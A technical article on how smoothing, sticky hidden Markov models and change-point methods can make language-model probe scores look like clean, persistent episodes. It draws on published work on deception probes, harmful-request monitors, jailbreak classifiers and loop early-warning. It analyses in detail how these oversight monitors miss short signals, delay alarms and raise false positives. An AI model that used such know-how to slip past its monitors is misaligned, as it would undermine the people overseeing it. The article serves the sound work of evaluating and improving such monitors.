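# Persistence assumptions in interpretability: when clean segments are real and when the method makes them

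## What it means to assume that a state persists

A *persistence prior* is an assumption, built into a method of analysis, that a state at one moment is likely to hold at the next. Researchers rely on such assumptions when they divide a long recording into episodes: a meeting into speakers' turns, an animal's movements into behaviours, or the current through a cell membrane into open and closed periods. More recently, they have applied the same tools to the internals of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The output is usually a series of *segments*, stretches of consecutive time points that share one label or level. However, a persistence prior can produce clean segments even when the system has none.

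A language model reads and writes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of *layers*. Each layer revises the list using that token and the ones before it. The list for one token at one layer is called an *activation*. The model learns how to compute these numbers during training, and their meaning is not obvious. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes interpretability as trying to find out what a model has learned and what produces its behaviour, when watching its outputs is not enough to tell.

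A standard interpretability tool is the *probe*, a small classifier that researchers train to read a single property from activations. A linear probe is a direction $\theta$, a list of weights as long as the activation $a$ (notation from *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, 2026). Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives a score, $\theta^\top a$. Training adjusts the weights until texts with the property score high and texts without it score low.

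Suppose a deception probe scores each token of a 400-token answer. The scores flicker, high on a verb, low on the comma after it, then high again. An analysis turns them into four clean blocks of about a hundred tokens each, alternating between low and high. The blocks may show that the model began honestly, turned deceptive, recovered and relapsed, or they may result from the analysis assuming that states persist.

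Probe readings do flicker like this in practice. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) probed seven models that write out long reasoning before they answer, to predict whether the answer would be harmful. When the probe read single tokens, the predicted probability changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next. Pooling the representations of all tokens so far, by average or by maximum, gave stable curves and better forecasts. With maximum pooling, a harmful answer ranked above a harmless one 92.5% of the time, compared with 72.0% using the last token alone. Pooling therefore recovered real information about the coming answer. That doesn't mean the model stayed in one state as it reasoned, because clues scattered over hundreds of tokens would improve the forecast just as well.

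### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayesian statistics separates the evidence in the data from the analyst's assumptions. The *likelihood* is how probable the observed score would be under each possible state. The *prior* is how probable each state was before seeing the score. Multiplying the two and rescaling so that the probabilities add to one gives the *posterior*, which is how probable each state is given the score.

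Suppose token 150, in the middle of a block of high scores, gets a low score that is three times as likely when deception is "off" as when it is "on". An analyst with no prior preference concludes that the state is off, with odds of 3 to 1. Another analyst is confident that token 149 was on and assumes odds of 9 to 1 that the state stays the same from one token to the next. After seeing the same score, her odds are 9 to 3, or 3 to 1, that token 150 is on, so she treats the block as unbroken.

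Many methods contain an unstated prior in the form of a penalty. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) explains that, for one family of interpretability tools, minimising an error plus a penalty amounts to maximising a log likelihood plus a log prior. If the error term is a negative log likelihood, a penalty of 5 for each extra boundary between segments is a prior under which each extra boundary makes a segmentation $e^5$, or about 148, times less probable.

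### Where persistence enters

Averaging is the least conspicuous way to assume that a state persists. An average over neighbouring tokens estimates the level at one token well only if the neighbours share that level. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) lists mean scores and exponential moving averages among the standard ways to combine token scores. One of the probes in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) slides a window along the text, averages the scores inside it and keeps the highest average.

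Change-point models make the assumption explicit. A *change point* is a moment at which, under the model, the distribution of the data switches. The usual objective, given in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026), sums how badly each segment fits its own simple description and adds a penalty that grows with the number of segments. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) also sets a minimum segment length of three observations. It treats each boundary only as a candidate, and would require a second kind of measurement to change at the same place before calling it a transition.

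Some algorithms will return as many boundaries as the analyst requests. *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* (2026) tracked the monthly shares of 17 topics in Reddit discussions about education. A penalised search found no break at any penalty tried, while two other algorithms, set to find from one to five breaks, returned whatever number was requested. The study attributes this to gradual drift, but still uses the two-break solution to divide the period into three phases. Such phases are convenient for describing a drift, but they aren't evidence that the topic shares changed abruptly.

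*Hidden Markov models* build persistence into the rules for moving between states. An unseen discrete state generates each observation, and each state depends only on the one before it. Fox, Sudderth and colleagues (2011), in *A sticky HDP-HMM with application to speaker diarization*, added a parameter, κ, that puts extra prior weight on staying in the same state. Models with this addition are called sticky. *Multimodal Hidden Markov Models for Persistent Emotional State Tracking* (2026) applies the idea to conversations, because an ordinary hidden Markov model can change the emotional state at every utterance.

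The last way to assume persistence is through training, and explaining it requires one more tool, the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE). An SAE is a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few *features* from a large learned dictionary. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) uses a dictionary of 16,384 features, of which about 20 are active at a typical token. Each feature is a direction, like a probe's, but researchers don't choose in advance what it should detect. Instead, they look at the texts that activate it and try to name the concept.

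Ordinary SAEs treat each token separately, and their features often flicker. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) changed the training objective to reward a designated fifth of the features when their values on one token resemble those on the previous token more than those from other texts. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) goes further and trains on the mean activation of a whole span, because conceptual features in a per-token SAE commonly fire at scattered positions rather than on neighbouring tokens. That finding casts doubt on the idea that such features are smooth. With either objective, steadiness in the output comes partly from the training, and there is no later smoothing step to switch off because the preference is already in the features.

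### Three claims a segment may support

Someone looking at the four blocks might take them as evidence for any of the following.

1. *Correlation*: the data are correlated over time, so scores close together in the text resemble each other more than scores far apart.
2. *Plateaus*: the system sits at one level for a while and then jumps to another, instead of drifting.
3. *Control*: the system holds a state that affects what it does next.

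*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (Harrasse, Lan and colleagues, 2026), for example, combines these claims. It proposes that a reasoning model occupies a discrete state, that this state persists, and that it governs how the model's activations evolve. The proposal may be right, but evidence for one part of it is not evidence for the others.

Correlation is the easiest to establish. The usual measure is *autocorrelation*, the correlation of a series with itself a fixed number of steps earlier. Language-model activations have plenty of this kind of structure. Lubana and colleagues found that the preceding 500 tokens account for up to 80% of the variance in the current activation. Not all of this structure comes from grammar within the sentence. Luo and colleagues compared natural documents with sequences stitched together from sentences of different documents,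 and found that after a feature fired, its trace in later activations faded more slowly in the natural text. The SAEs in that test had no persistence prior, so they cannot have created the difference.

But high autocorrelation is very weak evidence of plateaus, because a steady climb can produce the same value. Suppose two noiseless series each contain 400 scores, one per token. One rises in a straight line, and the other rises in four flat steps of 100 tokens each, at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, so that its mean is zero. For the stepped series, the squares add up to 500. The products of neighbouring scores add up to 495 within the steps and 1.25 across the three boundaries, so the autocorrelation at a distance of one token is 496.25/500 = 0.9925. For the straight line, centred on zero and rising by one unit per token, the products add up to 5,293,300.25 and the squares to 5,333,300, which again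 gives 0.9925.

A real model contains something close to the ramp. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. To do this, the model has to track how many characters the current line already contains. Ten features respond to the count, each over its own range. One is active from roughly 35 to 55 characters, and another from 45 to 65. The count rises with every token, and the activations follow it along a continuous curve, with each feature fading gradually as the next strengthens. Activations at nearby tokens are therefore correlated, but they don't form plateaus. An analyst who labelled every token with its strongest feature would still get clean segments.

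The claim about control also holds. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the activations for one count with the average activations for another, the model changed its decision about the line break. A quantity can affect behaviour without ever staying constant, so a later claim can be true even when an earlier one is false.

A property can also have plateaus without controlling the model's behavior. *Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) examined a property with only two values, since a gain or loss either exists only on paper or has been settled. In a story about an investor, this status would stay fixed for paragraphs and flip at the sentence in which she sells. That plateau follows from the nature of the property, as the experiment compared separate prompts and did not follow one text through time. From 756 matched pairs of prompts, Walsh and Barkett computed a direction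 at layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, and it separated "paper" from "settled" on held-out prompts. They then added the direction to the activations while the model chose a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs. The median change was zero at every strength. The mean wager rose by 12.80 francs under the strongest push toward "settled" and also rose, by 11.80 francs, under a push toward "paper".

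This null result does not rule out that the model uses the status, because the direction may be a poor way to control it. Even when Walsh and Barkett asked the model outright whether a case was settled, intervening on a closely related direction raised the share of "settled" answers only from 14.0% to 19.8%. In either case, the status could be read from the model but was not shown to affect its choices.

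This also happens outside wagers. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) took a truthfulness probe and removed different groups of SAE features from the model. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped that output in up to 27% of cases, while removing equally large groups that mattered only to the probe flipped it in 6%. The reverse mismatch can also occur. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that, in vision models that count objects, probes recover little about the count from some middle-layer activations, even though swapping those activations changes the answer. A flat, uninformative probe trace is therefore weak evidence that the probed activations don't affect the output.

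### When the assumption is right

Persistence priors are still useful when states do last, because neighbouring observations are then repeated measurements of the same state, and ignoring that discards information.

Suppose the true level of the probe score is 0.4 in one block and 0.6 in the next, and each token adds independent, bell-shaped noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. Sorting single tokens at a cutoff of 0.5 puts 37% of them in the wrong group, since the cutoff is only a third of a standard deviation from either level. Averaging 25 tokens from the same block reduces the noise's standard deviation by a factor of √25, to 0.06. The cutoff is then 1.67 standard deviations from either level, and the error rate drops to about 5%. This calculation requires that the tokens come from the same block and that their noise is independent.

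Speech in meetings fits the persistence assumption closely enough that its benefit can be measured against known speaker labels. Fox and colleagues divided recordings of 21 meetings by speaker. The lengths of the labelled turns roughly fitted a constant chance of ending at each quarter-second step, as a sticky hidden Markov model assumes. The sticky model had an error rate of 17.84% (19.01% before they ran one difficult meeting for longer), against 23.91% without the extra stickiness and 72.67% for a model that ignored the order of the observations. Yet the non-sticky model almost always had a higher likelihood on the sound data, because it split the speech into redundant states. Choosing the model by likelihood would therefore have given the worse segmentation.

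*Beyond Raw Detection Scores* (Wu, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for text. Penalising different labels on adjacent tokens improved detectors of machine-written prose. The penalty was weaker near the start of a text, where scores vary most. Here too the true labels were available for checking, and a passage written entirely by a machine has a single label by definition.

The best case for real plateaus comes from ion channels, the protein pores that let charged particles through cell membranes. Catacuzzeno and Franciolini (2025), in *Celebrating 50 Years of Single-Channel Recording with the Patch Clamp*, recount how Erwin Neher and Bert Sakmann recorded step-like currents of a few picoamps in 1976 through heavy background noise. A tighter seal between the glass pipette and the membrane later cut that noise from roughly 0.4 to 0.04 picoamps. If the steps had been a by-product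 of smoothing a noisy drift, the cleaner recordings should have shown the drift, but they showed sharper steps instead.

A segmentation can be wrong even when its prior about persistence is correct. Most ion channels do switch in the way a hidden Markov model describes, but *Analysis of patchclamp recordings* warns that standard versions of this model commonly give invalid reconstructions, because real recordings violate the assumptions about noise in the likelihood.

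Apart from rounding, a language model's activations contain no instrument noise. Running the same 400 tokens through the same model again produces the same token-to-token fluctuations in the probe scores, so better measurement can't remove them. The model computed these fluctuations, and an analyst who averages them away as noise has to argue that they are irrelevant to the state in question.

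## How averaging over tokens lengthens the episodes a probe shows

Averaging removes fluctuations but also adds persistence. Neighbouring values of a 16-token moving average share 15 of their 16 scores, so they resemble each other even when the scores are unrelated. The effect is easiest to measure on pure noise, where the method produces every episode in the output.

### Episodes in pure noise

Suppose a probe detects nothing at all, and its score $x_t$ at each token is an independent draw from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. An analyst replaces each score with the mean of the latest $w$ scores:

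$$y_t = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{k=0}^{w-1}x_{t-k}$$

Averaging $w$ independent scores reduces the variance to $\sigma^2/w$. Two neighbouring averages have $w-1$ scores in common, and each shared score adds $\sigma^2/w^2$ to their covariance. Dividing the total covariance, $(w-1)\sigma^2/w^2$, by the variance gives the correlation between neighbours:

$$\rho = \frac{w-1}{w}$$

An episode of "high" or "low" scores ends when the average changes sign. To get the probability of that, picture a random point in a plane, equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, and two axes through the origin that meet at an angle $\theta$. If the point is Gaussian, its positions along the two axes are Gaussian too, with correlation $\cos\theta$. The positions have opposite signs when the point falls in either of two wedges, each of angle $\theta$, out of the full circle of $2\pi$. So for two neighbouring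 averages

$$P(\text{sign change}) = \frac{2\theta}{2\pi} = \frac{\arccos\rho}{\pi}$$

The *run length* is the number of consecutive tokens before the sign changes, and its mean is one divided by the probability of a sign change. Without averaging, $\rho = 0$ and the probability is 1/2, so runs last 2 tokens on average and a 400-token answer shows about 200 episodes. With $w = 16$, $\rho$ is 0.9375, its arccosine is 0.355 radians and the probability falls to 0.113. Runs then last 8.8 tokens on average, and the same answer shows about 45 episodes. Some of those will last 20 tokens or more, which is long enough to cover a sentence, and a reader may try to explain them.

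For wide windows the mean run length is close to $2.2\sqrt{w}$, so doubling the episode length takes a window four times as wide. Averaging over separate blocks, such as sentences, also lengthens runs. The signs of neighbouring blocks are then independent, so a run lasts two blocks on average, which is 32 tokens if each block has 16.

Many monitors use an *exponential moving average* instead, which mixes each new score with the previous average:

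$$y_t = \alpha x_t + (1-\alpha)\,y_{t-1}$$

On independent noise, neighbouring values of the exponential average have a correlation of $1-\alpha$, so setting $\alpha = 1/w$ gives the same mean run length as averaging over a window of $w$ tokens. The exponential average leaves less noise, with a variance of $\alpha\sigma^2/(2-\alpha)$. At $\alpha = 1/16$ this is $\sigma^2/31$, about half the variance of the 16-token mean. Setting $\alpha = 2/(w+1)$, or 0.118 for 16 tokens, matches the variance instead and gives a mean run length of 6.4 tokens.

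The table applies the formula to settings that occur in published probes, with independent Gaussian scores as the input.

| Smoothing | Correlation between neighbours | Mean run length (tokens) | Episodes in 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.0 | 200 |
| Exponential, α = 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 133 |
| Mean of 10 | 0.9 | 7.0 | 57 |
| Mean of 16, or exponential with α = 1/16 | 0.9375 | 8.8 | 45 |
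| Mean of 16, then exponential with α = 0.1 | 0.995 | 31 | 13 |

The last row shows what happens when one smoother runs on top of another.

Real probe scores are rarely independent, and smoothing amplifies any short-range correlation between them. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 between scores one token apart and halves with each additional token. Runs in the raw scores then average 3 tokens, while runs in their 16-token mean average 14.7. All of these figures are for a cutoff at the mean score. An alarm usually has a much higher cutoff, which makes high episodes rarer and shorter, but they are still longer than without smoothing.

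### Waves from random numbers

The economist Eugen Slutsky demonstrated this effect in *The Summation of Random Causes as the Source of Cyclic Processes* (1937). He took moving sums of random digits from lottery draws, and the sums rose and fell in waves that looked much like the record of British business cycles.

Principal component analysis can produce a related artefact when analysts use it to summarise many smooth time series. The method finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variance, and so on. These directions are called components, and if each data point is a whole time series, each component is a curve over time. Maxwell Shinn proved in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023) that smooth data can have oscillating components even when nothing in the data oscillates.

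In smoothed noise, the covariance between two moments depends only on how far apart they are, so the principal components are close to sine waves. In raw independent noise, every direction has the same variance and no wave dominates. Smoothing concentrates the variance in the slow waves, which makes them the leading components. Ordinary cross-validation, which checks a pattern on held-back data, doesn't expose this artefact because the held-back data are equally smooth.

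Dyer and Kording (2023) point out in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, a commentary on Shinn's work, that methods like principal component analysis optimise particular statistical features of the data, which need not match the most intuitive explanation. Someone who smoothed the probe scores of a thousand answers and then computed principal components could easily find a slow wave and name its peaks "planning" and "checking". The answers might have real phases, but the wave would appear even if they didn't.

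### Why monitors smooth anyway

People who build monitors usually want to know whether an answer contains something harmful, and smoothing can help a great deal in detecting it. Suppose a harmful passage lasts $L$ tokens and raises the score by $\delta$, against independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The average over a window of $w$ tokens inside the passage is $\delta\sqrt{w}/\sigma$ standard deviations above the background. If the window is longer than the passage, only $L$ of its tokens have the raised score, and the figure is $L\delta/(\sigma\sqrt{w})$. The first expression grows with $w$ and the second shrinks, so the best window is as long as the passage.

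For a 16-token passage with $\delta = 0.2$ and $\sigma = 0.3$, as in the earlier example of blocks at 0.4 and 0.6, a single token is 0.67 standard deviations above the background. The average over the 16 tokens is 2.67 standard deviations above it, but the average over a 400-token answer is only 0.53 above it, which is worse than the single token.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, met the second problem when they trained probes on the activations of a Claude model to detect requests for help with biological weapons. Their first probe averaged activations over the whole prompt. It did poorly on long inputs, where the dangerous part might be a tiny fraction of the text. They kept the training method but changed the evaluation. The new version computed a score between 0 and 1 for each token, took an exponential average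 with $\alpha = 0.5$, and kept the highest value:

$$\text{EMA}_t = 0.5\,s_t + 0.5\,\text{EMA}_{t-1},\qquad \text{score} = \max_t \text{EMA}_t$$

For comparison, the team trained separate classifiers of several sizes. The whole-prompt probe did worse than the smallest, which would take about 0.6% as much compute to run as the monitored model. With the exponential average, the probe performed between classifiers that would take about 2% and 9%. The gain came from averaging over less text and taking the maximum. Starting from zero, one token with a score of 1 raises the exponential average only to 0.5, and four in a row raise it to 0.94, so the persistence prior is mild.

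Taking the maximum of short averages can cause many false alarms, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* shows for requests about cyberattacks. On prompts in which the attack sat among long stretches of code, a linear probe with whole-prompt averaging missed 99.13% of attacks. Using the maximum of an exponential average reduced that to 1.73%. However, false alarms rose from 0.5% to 13.55% on long harmless prompts, and from 8.2% to 75.41% on harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, so there were a vast number of chance fluctuations that could produce a high maximum.

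The team's preferred probe replaces the exponential average with a weighted mean over a sliding window of 10 tokens, and again keeps the maximum:

$$\bar v_t = \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j},\qquad \text{score} = \max_t \bar v_t$$

Here $v_j$ is the score for token $j$, and $a_j$ is a weight that the probe learns to compute from the token's activation, so an uninformative comma can get a small weight. The probe has ten sets of these scores and weights. It missed 3.03% of the long-prompt attacks and raised false alarms on 1.23% of the long harmless prompts. Its combined error, which penalises false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily, was 2.64%, compared with 6.18% for the whole-prompt linear probe and 8.63% for the exponential one.

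The improvement may not have come from the window, because the new probe also used a small neural network, while the older ones were linear. A closer comparison keeps the trained probe and changes only how it combines tokens at test time. Taking the single highest-scoring token in each of the ten sets gave an error of 2.50%, statistically indistinguishable from the 2.64% with the window. In a version with twenty sets, the window did better, with an error of 2.74% against 4.50%. The evidence for using a 10-token window at test time is therefore mixed, although the probe as a whole clearly improved on the older ones.

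### Smoothing during training

Constitutional Classifiers are Anthropic's filters against jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. The newer version, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe, includes a linear probe that monitors the answer as the model writes it. For each token the probe computes a *logit*, a score that can take any value and that a standard formula converts into a probability. During training, the logits pass through a sliding mean:

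$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k},\qquad M = 16$$

Averaging is meant to require consistent evidence, so that one token with a misleadingly high activation doesn't flag an entire harmless conversation. A second change addresses the labels, which apply to a whole exchange and don't show where in it the harm occurs. The training loss gives each position a weight that grows exponentially with $\bar z_t$. A low score on the harmless opening of a harmful answer then adds almost nothing to the loss, while a confident false alarm in a harmless answer adds a lot.

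At deployment, an exponential average replaces the sliding mean because it stores only one number between tokens instead of the last 16 scores. The team tested the design on about 7,000 jailbreak attempts, with every probe set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ordinary conversations. The probe with neither smoothing nor weighting let the most attacks through. Adding either one helped, and using both worked best, with about 1.4% of attacks succeeding. Performance was best with a window of around 16 tokens and worse with much shorter or longer ones.

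The calculation above would predict a peak like that if the useful evidence clustered over roughly 16 tokens. Scattered clues would produce the same peak, as with the pooled probes described earlier, so it is only weak evidence of a state that lasts that long. The test also counted an attack as stopped if the probe flagged it at any point in the answer, so the choice of 16 tokens reflects which answers the probe caught, not when it caught them.

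Smoothing a linear probe's logits during training also means fitting the probe to averaged activations. The logit is a weighted sum of the activation's entries, so the mean of 16 logits equals the logit of the mean activation. Turn-averaged sparse autoencoders use the same averaging over a whole span. Removing the smoothing later would show how this probe's scores vary from token to token, but those scores may differ from those of a probe trained on single tokens.

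He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, start from the same 16-token mean and ask for more consistency. They were concerned about harmless expert discussions that use the vocabulary of weapons research, since one alarming term can dominate a probe's decision. In training, their method ranks the window means from highest to lowest, $\bar z_{(1)}, \bar z_{(2)}, \dots$, and scores the whole exchange by the mean of the top eight:

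$$\text{score} = \frac{\bar z_{(1)}+\bar z_{(2)}+\dots+\bar z_{(8)}}{8}$$

For harmless exchanges only, it adds a penalty on the spread of the window scores:

$$\frac{\sum_t p_t(\bar z_t-\mu)^2}{\sum_t p_t}$$

The weight $p_t$ is larger for windows with higher scores, and $\mu$ is the weighted mean of $\bar z_t$. With the threshold set to allow 1% false positives, the method increased the share of harmful exchanges detected by 35.55% relative to earlier streaming probes. Its advantage over the plain 16-token method was smaller. On a measure that emphasises low false-positive rates, the gain was 1.6 to 7.9 percentage points on chemical weapons, depending on the model, and 0.3 to 1.1 points on general high-stakes conversations.

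The formulas impose less persistence than the name "coherence" suggests. Neighbouring windows share 15 tokens, and the eight chosen windows can all be neighbours. One extreme token lies in 16 windows, so it can account for all eight. Shuffling the windows would also leave the penalty unchanged. Only the original 16-token mean uses neighbouring tokens as evidence about each other.

Detection got worse when He and colleagues applied the spread penalty to harmful exchanges as well, which counts against long harmful states. They explain that genuine evidence of harm can appear in separate places, such as a request and a later elaboration. At deployment, though, their formula applies an exponential average with a weight of 0.1 to scores that the 16-token mean has already smoothed. The last row of the table above shows that this combination produces episodes of about 31 tokens from pure noise.

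### Recurrent probes and finer labels

A fixed window treats every passage alike. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, instead let the probe learn how long to remember. Their Iris Cyber Probe reads the activations of Beam, a large model from Reflection AI, through a small recurrent network called a minGRU. The network keeps 128 numbers as its memory and updates each of them at every token:

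$$u_t = (1-g_t)\,u_{t-1} + g_t\,c_t$$

This is an exponential average in which the network computes both the new value $c_t$ and the mixing weight $g_t$ from the current token. A weight near zero keeps the old value, and a weight near one replaces it. The probe can therefore keep the value from a harmful request for many tokens and replace it when the model begins to refuse, which a fixed $\alpha$ does not allow.

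The labels are finer too. A language model divided each conversation into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation, and labelled every chunk as harmful or harmless. Alfano and colleagues trained the same network with chunk labels and with one label for the whole conversation, at three learning rates. They scored detection from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect), counting only false-positive rates up to 10%. At the middle learning rate, chunk labels gave 0.896 for locating harmful requests and 0.860 for locating harmful assistance, compared with 0.654 and 0.624 for whole-conversation labels. Whole-conversation labels did slightly better at recognising which conversations contained harm anywhere, with 0.960 compared with 0.943 for chunk labels. The other two learning rates gave the same ordering.

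So a probe can become better at detecting harm while becoming much worse at locating it, which matters for interpreting existing probes. Alfano and colleagues compare six earlier probes. The four that combine scores across tokens were all trained on labels for whole turns or conversations, while the two trained on labels for tokens or chunks had no memory of their own.

Memory helped in the Iris tests. With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in the validation data, the recurrent probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks, while a probe that scored each token separately detected 83.3%. The recurrent probe also flagged more harmless chunks (10.8% against 8.7%). Plain smoothing was less useful. The team tried averaging over four tokens and not averaging at all, and four of the six selected architectures used no averaging, including the recurrent probe and the probe without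 memory.

Even with chunk labels, the timing was approximate. Of 2,828 harmful conversations, the first alarm came before the first harmful chunk in 279, inside it in 1,586, and after it in 795. The remaining 168 had no alarm. "Inside" is also a loose standard, because the training data contain about one labelled chunk per 2,000 tokens. The probe flagged 21.0% of chunks labelled harmless in harmful conversations, but only 0.80% in wholly harmless ones. When the team read a number of these chunks, many appeared harmful and the labels looked wrong. The same pattern would appear if the probe's memory of earlier tokens faded too slowly, and the reported rates are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

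### What smoothing does to onset and duration

Suppose the true score has no noise. It jumps from 0 to 1, stays there for a while and drops back, and an analyst applies a 16-token mean with a cutoff of 0.5. The mean rises by 1/16 per token and reaches the cutoff after 8 tokens. It falls at the same rate, so it returns to the cutoff 8 tokens after the true end. A long episode keeps its duration but appears 8 tokens late.

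Changing the cutoff also changes the apparent duration. At 0.25, the episode seems to begin 4 tokens late and end 12 tokens late, so it looks 8 tokens too long. At 0.75, it looks 8 tokens too short. With a cutoff of 0.5, an episode shorter than 8 tokens is missed because the mean never reaches the cutoff. Two long episodes separated by a gap shorter than 8 tokens merge because the mean never falls below the cutoff between them.

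Averaging is most misleading when a spike is isolated. If one token scores 16 and all the others score 0, a 16-token moving average is 1 for 16 tokens and 0 everywhere else. The result is a flat segment with sharp edges, although the event lasted one token. An exponential average turns the same spike into a jump followed by a gradual decay, which at least doesn't look like a plateau.

These distortions don't matter for a monitor that only has to decide whether an answer contains harm. An 8-token delay or a merged pair of episodes doesn't change that decision, and the reduction in noise improves it. Most evaluations score this kind of decision.

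### Measuring when an alarm comes

*Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) introduces PREWARN, an evaluation that measures the timing of alarms. It applies to any failure with an *onset*, the token at which the failure begins. PREWARN first sets an alarm threshold on validation data so that, for example, at most 5% of healthy answers set off an alarm. It then runs the monitor on new answers with the same threshold and compares each alarm's position with the onset.

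The team tried it on repetition loops, in which a model repeats the same text until it reaches the token limit. They sampled ten answers to each of 3,630 prompts from three open models, Apertus, Llama and Mistral, with a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer. A language model marked where each loop began, and people checked every test answer that reached the limit. They defined the onset as the first token of the first cycle, before any text has repeated. Loops are a favourable case for persistence because, by definition, each one lasts until the end of the answer.

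The usual measure of a monitor is *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen failing answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Here an answer's score was the highest score of any of its tokens, wherever that token was. To show what this leaves out, De Negri and colleagues included a rule that ignores the model and flags only the last token of an answer that hits the length limit. Its AUROC was between 0.9988 and 0.9995, matching that of the best probes, although its alarm comes thousands of tokens too late. In another test, they kept only the highest-scoring token of each answer, which removed nearly every early warning but didn't change AUROC.

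They also ranked 27 probes by AUROC and by the share of the last 256 tokens before the onset that each probe flagged. The rank correlation between the two was only 0.33, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A team that uses AUROC to choose its smoothing window could therefore choose one that makes the timing worse without noticing.

With 5% false alarms allowed, a linear probe on the unmodified model raised its first alarm before the onset in 66% of detected loops on Apertus, 59% on Llama and 26% on Mistral. Alarms placed at random would have come early in 25%, 34% and 17% of the loops they caught, respectively. The following table gives the median position of the first alarm for three false-alarm budgets, in tokens relative to the onset, with negative numbers for early warnings.

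| Model | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms | 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | +38 | −172 | −253 |
| Llama | +250 | −137 | −368 |
| Mistral | +300 | +108 | +57 |

On Llama, the median start of the flagged period moves by 618 tokens across the table, although the probe and the text stay the same. An analyst who took the first crossing as the moment the model entered a looping state would largely be measuring the choice of threshold. Part of the early warning may also come from tracking how long the answer has run rather than from detecting loops, because on Apertus and Llama the onset usually came after a healthy answer would have finished.

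Long windows did no better. Two of the comparison rules measured how repetitive the recent text had been, and the selection procedure gave them windows of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens. On all three models, they flagged more of the 256 tokens before the onset than the probe did. But they also flagged much of the text before that, and their median first alarm came 148 to 301 tokens after the onset. Their scores are higher throughout a repetitive answer and carry little information about when the loop starts.

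The most direct test of a persistence prior was a variant in which an alarm requires $m$ consecutive tokens above the threshold:

$$\text{first alarm} = \min\{t : s_{t'} \ge \tau \text{ for all } t' \in (t-m,\, t]\}$$

De Negri and colleagues compared runs of $m = 1$, 16 and 64 tokens, recalibrating the threshold $\tau$ each time to keep false alarms at 5%. Requiring a run of high scores eliminates isolated false alarms, which allows a lower threshold that many more tokens exceed. With the Mistral probe, moving from 1 to 64 tokens raised the share of the loop above the threshold from 57% to 96%. In the 256 tokens before the onset, the share rose from 3% to 41%. A plot of the flagged tokens would have looked much more like one continuous state that began before the loop. Yet the median first alarm moved from 108 to 114 tokens after the onset. Requiring consecutive flags didn't make the first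 alarm earlier on the other models either.

### Uses of a smoothed trace

A smoothed trace is a reasonable basis for deciding whether to block an answer or send it to a classifier that uses more compute, and for ranking answers for human review. It can also show that one group of answers scores higher than another, if both went through the same smoother. In these uses the average is a detector, and we can check whether it works by measuring its error rates on labelled data.

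Anyone who counts episodes, measures how long they last or dates their start should show the unsmoothed scores alongside the trace, state the window or $\alpha$, and repeat the analysis with other thresholds. A boundary is uncertain by at least the width of the window, and a claim about onset needs to be checked against onsets annotated independently of the probe. The observed run lengths also need a baseline, either from the noise formula or from *surrogate data*, artificial series that keep chosen properties of the original scores but remove the property being tested.

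The baseline can also give evidence that an episode isn't just an effect of smoothing. If the four clean blocks of about 100 tokens in the 400-token answer had appeared with a 16-token mean, independent noise would have given about 45 episodes instead, and a run of 100 tokens would have been extremely unlikely. For noise alone to give a mean run of 100 tokens, the window would have to be about 2,000 tokens wide, five times the length of the answer. Smoothing independent noise can't explain those blocks, so the raw scores must have had some slower structure, though it could be a gradual drift instead of a series of states.

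## How change-point models cut drift and correlated noise into flat segments

A change-point model is the standard tool for locating where slow structure in probe scores changes. Most of these models fit only flat segments separated by jumps, so they also represent slow drift or correlated noise as a series of plateaus.

### The penalised objective

Let $y_1,\dots,y_n$ be the scores and $\tau_1<\dots<\tau_m$ the positions of $m$ change points, with $\tau_0=0$ and $\tau_{m+1}=n$. Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley (2011), in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost*, give the usual objective, which the analyst minimises over both the number of change points and their positions:

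$$\sum_{i=1}^{m+1} C\big(y_{(\tau_{i-1}+1):\tau_i}\big) + \beta m$$

The term $C$ measures the misfit within one segment. For a constant level with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, it is the sum of squared distances from the segment's mean, divided by $2\sigma^2$. Without the penalty $\beta$, the best solution would put every token in its own segment.

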